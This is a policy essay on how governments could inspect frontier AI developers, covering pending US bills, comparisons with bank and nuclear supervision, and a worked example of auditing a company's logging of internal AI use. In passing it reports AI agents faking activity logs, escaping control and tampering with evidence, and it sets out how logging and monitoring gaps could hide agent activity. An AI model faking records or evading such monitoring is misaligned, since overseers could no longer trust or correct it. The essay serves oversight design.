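A government could inspect only the largest developers, so the burden would fall on incumbents. Evidence from other industries is also fairly reassuring. Workplaces that California inspected showed no detectable loss of jobs, and banks that received extra supervision didn't grow more slowly, though neither result comes from an industry that changes as fast as AI. Kierans and colleagues believe aviation's documentation rules have helped innovation by making liability more predictable. But an AI company that releases a model every few months couldn't wait as long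 for approval as an aircraft manufacturer does.

The harder version of this objection concerns China. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former US energy official, argues in *Regulating AI Development* that slowing Western developers without slowing others equally would be "strategic abdication". He thinks it matters a great deal which country leads. If he is right, every delay harms security as well as profits. But inspectors can read records and test systems while the work continues, which takes up some engineers' time but needn't delay a launch. An order to stop would cause a delay, and a government would have to decide whether the danger justified it.

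### Software without a single site

Koonin also makes the strongest argument that inspection can't work for AI as it does for nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency can look for uranium enrichment plants, which are large, need special materials and leave physical traces. AI developers use chips that anybody can buy, in data centres that look much like any others. An outsider can't tell whether a company renting computers is training a model or forecasting the weather. The finished model is a file that somebody can send around the world in seconds.

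He adds that bank supervisors have leverage because banks depend on charters, deposit insurance and the central bank. An AI company that disliked its supervisors could move abroad, spread its work across several countries or publish its model for anyone to use.

This is a strong argument against trying to control AI development everywhere. An American inspectorate couldn't find a secret foreign project, and it would do nothing about a dangerous model that somebody had already published. The argument is much weaker against inspecting known companies. Koonin himself wants frontier developers in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to make them available to a government body. He sees "genuine merit" in examiners who engage with companies continuously and can require them to reduce a risk before it becomes a crisis. His main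 condition is that nobody should confuse such oversight with global control.

Moving abroad would also do less to help a company avoid inspection than he suggests. A government could make inspection a condition of selling AI services, as the FDA does with foreign medicines. That would work on a company with many American customers, but not on one that gives its model away.

Banks don't keep their risks in one building either. According to the LessWrong essay, supervisors can do almost all of their work in finance remotely, and AI will probably be more like banking than nuclear power in this respect. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency tends to place staff permanently in large banks' offices, while British regulators tend not to.

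### Where AI is easier to inspect

The small number of companies is a big advantage for an inspectorate. The LessWrong essay counts three to six American developers at the frontier, compared with 54 nuclear power plants. In 2014, the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working full time on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size for five AI developers would total 75 to 100 people, which is a small government agency, though a lot of people to hire from a scarce pool of experts. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private auditors could.

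AI developers also leave unusually good records. A log of an AI test can contain every action the model took, whereas reactor operators may not remember why they ignored a leak ten years ago. Anthropic found its first three break-ins in only about a day. An AI inspector could search the whole archive for attempts to reach the internet, while a drug inspector has to go through drawers by hand. The AI inspector could also run the same model again under the same conditions to find out what went wrong, which is impossible with a reactor accident.

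Some of this checking could be continuous. FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight, uses software to search reports of all trades on US securities markets for signs of manipulation. An AI regulator could receive data from a developer's internal monitoring systems in the same way. Automatic checks work best on standardised data, so people would still have to ask about anything unusual.

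Good records don't prevent evasion. Financial firms ban staff from discussing work on personal email or messaging services so that supervisors can read what they write, but bankers can still talk in person. Supervisors also depend on the company to sort the records, because there are far more than they could read. An AI system under inspection may also tamper with the evidence, a problem bank examiners haven't had to face. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs in the summer of 2026, so an inspector would need a second set of records that the models couldn't access.

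## What would inspection of a frontier AI developer involve?

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI to consider, none of which has become law. All three would let the federal government block a dangerous model, but only one would put government evaluators inside the companies. The other two would rely on private organisations for the checking.

### Who would do the checking

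The developers' own proposals focus mainly on testing models. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework would make CAISI's tests for severe risks compulsory. It would also add audits by outside firms, safety reports that readers can compare across companies, and conditions on what the government buys. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that these requirements depend on test methods and other groundwork that don't exist yet.

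Anthropic has proposed FAA-style testing. Besides a final test, copying the FAA properly would require officials to agree on a test plan with the developer in advance, confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get, and visit the teams that train and monitor it.

Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors examine the whole company, including its governance records, its staff and how it divides its computing power. They recommend that all frontier developers meet the first of four assurance levels now, and that the companies closest to the state of the art meet the second soon. Auditors at the second level would see more confidential material and rely less on the company's statements. They also want every finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. Government inspectors should copy that idea, since a finding about a logging system is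 of little use after the company replaces the system.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to run the tests. The science of testing is immature, and much of the best independent work comes from small groups such as METR, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A licensed industry would attract money and talent to testing. That may be true in the long run, but a government that waited for the industry to grow would have no one to inspect developers in the meantime.

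Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the campaign group that criticised SB 53 for its lack of verification, would therefore start with government officials as inspectors. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that one group of government examiners test models while a standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervisors at the largest banks, examines how each company works. ARI gives a good reason for doing both, which is that a test can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing about it, while an examination can reveal that the company never ran the test.

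Private verifiers would join later, and only for kinds of risk where the government had certified that enough good verifiers existed. At first, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would examine the same risk itself. Eventually, the government would assign a second verifier instead. Developers would pay into a fund that the regulator controls, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer. These rules deal with the main weakness of auditors paid by the company they audit. The government would keep doing some examinations itself so that its staff could still tell when a verifier had done a poor job.

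Under ARI's plan, developers would also file quarterly reports with the government on how far AI had taken over their own research (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, October 2026). The reports would include the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of the results that a person checks. Developers would report any major change within four business days. They could get these numbers wrong, but an examiner with access to the records could recalculate them.

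*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes stationing federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models. It compares them to the Pentagon staff who oversee production inside weapons factories. Federal agencies would first write a scale of AI hazards, like the one for nuclear facilities, with safeguards for each level. The examiners would deal only with national security, not business decisions or content moderation. This limit matters because Chinese officials have used similar visits to check a model's politics.

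Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). The EU would need a new law to do this. If the law also covered laboratories in the United States, the American government might well object to European officials working inside its most strategic companies.

Martino Lena thinks access is only the first step, because a safety result can depend on judgements that look like technical details. For example, when OpenAI tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted the model's refusals as successes, assuming that a model that declines a task may be able to do it. This was a cautious choice, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a safer-looking score. She wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where developers make such choices and have each developer record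 what it decided. An inspector could use that list to decide what to ask and to notice when one company's choices differ from the others'.

### What the bills would allow

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have required regular independent audits of large developers. It would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the part that overrode state laws.

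On 23 July, Obernolte and Franklin introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on two kinds of private check. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an auditor every year to determine whether it had followed its own safety framework. The roughly five developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks were good enough.

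The auditor and the verifier would both have access to whatever records, staff and systems they reasonably needed, and the verifier's work would cover models that the developer uses only internally. At least every six months, the verifier would have to send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before officials saw it. But the developer would choose both the auditor and the verifier. It could also restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying, which is reasonable for protecting trade secrets but makes it harder to reconstruct later how the auditor reached a conclusion.

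Officials would mostly read the results of private verifiers' assessments. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute, criticises the July bill for providing no subpoenas, no power to demand documents and no budget. That is slightly too harsh, because the Commerce Department could ask for a verifier's unredacted report and the evidence behind it. It could also order a repeat of an earlier assessment, much like the backchecks in Gujarat, but a private verifier would carry that out too. The bill would shield verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would risk little more than its licence. ARI opposes immunity for verifiers once the government relies on their work.

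The bill handles incidents better than SB 53 does. It would make theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model reportable within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, so the escape of OpenAI's agents would almost certainly have qualified.

By December, the House and Senate had stronger bills to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, which Obernolte has not formally joined, with two newer bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, and private verifiers would do the testing. Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

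The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally and before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could also limit how quickly a company increased its models' capabilities and require people to keep meaningful control of AI research. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the bill on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). They released a draft text on 2 December, Targeted News Service reports.

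| Proposal | Who would check | When | What the government could stop | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI's blueprint | Government examiners, later with private verifiers | On a schedule, and after incidents or tips | Development, internal use or release, for 72 hours unless it goes to court | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Yearly audits; verifiers' reports at least every six months | Development, internal use or release, if a catastrophe is imminent | Trahan has published a revised bill |
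| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Before release | Release of an advanced model without approval | In the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal use and before release | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |

None of the three current bills would displace stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but most of it would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If the president signed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until July 2028. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers wouldn't start much sooner, since the July text gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the licensing rules and gives developers up to a year after the department licenses the first verifier.

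The bills must also pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, or they will have to be reintroduced. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. In December, the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three leading bills with a sponsor from each party.

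The Trump administration has acted without Congress. Its SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. ARI writes that the administration now regularly blocks the release of frontier models, using criteria it hasn't specified, although testing under the June executive order was voluntary. Officials may therefore already be able to stop a launch in practice, but they lack a published standard and inspectors who could establish whether a company meets it.

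### Checking one promise on site

Suppose a government inspector with a full right of access visits a developer that has promised that "all internal use of our strongest model is logged and reviewed".

The inspector starts by asking what the company means by "use" and "reviewed". "Use" might cover an engineer who types a question, an agent that works through the night, or a test with thousands of copies of the model. "Reviewed" might mean that a person read the record or that software scanned it. She gets the definitions in writing before she mentions any dates, so that nobody can narrow them later to exclude an awkward case. If the company's definition of "use" leaves out automated agents, she records that as a finding.

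The inspector then picks five days from the past three months: an ordinary Wednesday, a Sunday, the rushed day before a major launch, the day after engineers updated the logging software, and a day chosen at random. The company learns the dates when she asks for the records, and she asks its staff not to delete anything in the meantime.

The inspector searches the logging database herself, because an exported spreadsheet could leave out rows. An engineer gives her a read-only account for this. She also saves a digital fingerprint of the results, a short code that would no longer match them if somebody altered them.

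So far, she has only a list of sessions that the company logged. A session here means one continuous run of the model for one person or one automated task. To find sessions that nobody logged, she needs a second list that doesn't depend on the logging system. The company probably has several, because it needs them to operate:

- The scheduling software records which chips ran which job.
- The login system records who connected and when.
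- The network equipment records traffic to and from the machines that run the model.

She combines these into a list of sessions for the five days and compares it with the log.

The developer keeps all of these records itself, so if it rents its chips, the inspector also checks the cloud provider's bills. Suppose the provider charged for 1,000,000 chip-hours in one week, and the developer attributes 700,000 to training, 200,000 to customers and 70,000 to logged internal use. That leaves 30,000 unexplained. Most of those hours may come from idle machines and failed jobs, but she can ask which machines were involved and look at what ran on them. This method could catch a large secret project, but not a few unlogged sessions on a handful of chips, which would use too few hours to notice in the totals.

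### Why the list matters more than the sample

Software could compare two complete lists of sessions in minutes if their entries had matching reference numbers. Often they won't, and a person will have to trace each session through several systems, so the inspector will have to take a sample.

If 5% of sessions went unlogged, each session she picks at random has a 95% chance of being a logged one. The chance that all 60 in a sample are logged is 0.95^60, or about 5%. She therefore has a 1 − 0.95^60 chance of finding at least one unlogged session, which is about 95%. Smaller gaps are much harder to find:

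| Share of sessions unlogged | Chance that a sample of 60 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

A clean sample of 60 would be good evidence that the company logs most sessions, but it wouldn't prove the word "all".

These figures hold only if she draws the sample from the independent list. A sample of any size from the company's log would contain no unlogged sessions, even if many existed. An auditor can easily make this mistake when the company offers to supply the sample.

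Gaps in logging tend to occur together. One research team might run agents on its own machines, log nothing, and account for 0.5% of all sessions. A random sample of 60 sessions from the whole company would miss that team about 74% of the time (0.995^60). If an inspector instead samples a few sessions from every team, she will find the problem in the first session she checks from that team. She needs a complete list of teams and machines to do this, and the cloud provider's bills can help confirm it.

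Next she looks up who reviewed each logged session in her sample, when, and how long the record was open. A reviewer who approved 400 sessions in an hour spent an average of nine seconds on each. She chooses two reviewers and an engineer to interview separately, without a manager in the room. She can ask the engineer what happens to the model when the logging service fails. If the model keeps running, there have probably been unlogged sessions on every day the service failed, and she can look up those days.

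### Grading the finding and acting on it

Suppose three of the 60 sessions are missing from the log. That disproves the claim that all sessions are logged, but it is a poor estimate of the size of the gap, since the true share of missing sessions could plausibly be from about 1% to 14%. The more useful finding is that all three came from agents with internet access on one group of machines, where a software update had switched off the logging 19 days earlier.

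The inspector could grade this as the NRC grades a fault at a reactor, by asking how much protection the company lost and for how long. A four-minute gap in the logs during a system crash, on machines with no outside connection, would be minor. Running agents with internet access for nineteen days without logging is serious even if they did nothing wrong, because nobody could have known if they had. It would be worse if a manager had seen the gap and not fixed it. She would want the company to stop those agents that day, restore the logging, search other records for anything the agents did, and explain why its own checks had missed the problem. She would then return unannounced to see whether the repair had lasted.

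The emergency powers in the bills wouldn't much help an inspector who found that a developer's system for logging its AI agents was broken. The July FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model only if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as SB 53, and a broken logging system falls far short of that. If the developer had promised in its framework to log these agents, the Attorney General could sue, because the bill requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. A court could then impose up to $1 million for each day of the violation. If the developer had made no such promise, a verifier could only recommend that it start logging them. The developer would have to reply within 14 days, but the bill itself sets no penalty for rejecting the recommendation.

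ARI's approach fits this case better. Each developer would have to state in its framework, in advance, the conditions for stopping work. If the company and the examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they settled the dispute. That would give examiners a lot of leverage, so ARI would need a quick way to settle disputes. Otherwise, one stubborn examiner could hold up a company for months.

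For all of these powers, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises the practical question of whether anybody has ever tested the procedure for shutting a model down. The inspector could ask for a drill in which she chooses a group of agents, asks the staff to stop them, and times how long it takes. The answer isn't obvious even at a leading developer, since OpenAI had to shut down a second version of its research model days after the first.

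### How many people it would take

Giving each of five frontier developers two resident inspectors, as nuclear plants have, would take ten people. They would get to know the staff, watch the work and follow up small oddities, but they couldn't do everything described above. AI agents work at night too, and two inspectors on 40-hour weeks would cover less than half of the week's 168 hours, even if their shifts never overlapped.

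They would need specialists to support them. The following illustrative calculation assumes that each specialist has 40 working weeks a year after holidays and training, and that each developer has four in-depth inspections and produces three models that need testing each year.

| Role | Work | People |
|---|---|---:|
| Resident inspectors | Two at each of five developers | 10 |
| Inspection specialists | 20 inspections a year, each with six people for eight weeks | 24 |
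| Model testers | 15 models a year, each with eight people for five weeks | 15 |
| Managers, lawyers and support staff | One for every four of the others | 12 |
| Total | | 61 |

That is about 12 people per developer, somewhat fewer than the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks, so the figure is at least plausible. The estimate depends most on how often companies produce new models. If they produced twice as many, the agency would need another 15 testers and a few more support staff.

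Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. At $500,000 a person per year, including equipment and travel, the agency would cost about $30 million a year, or $6 million per developer. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so a fee covering its full share of the agency's cost would add less than 0.2% to that spending.

Hiring would be much harder. The agency would need perhaps 40 people who could navigate a frontier developer's systems. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory, which would help the agency compete with developers' salaries. The agency could also start with the ten residents and one inspection team, then use the first few visits to learn which other specialists it needs.
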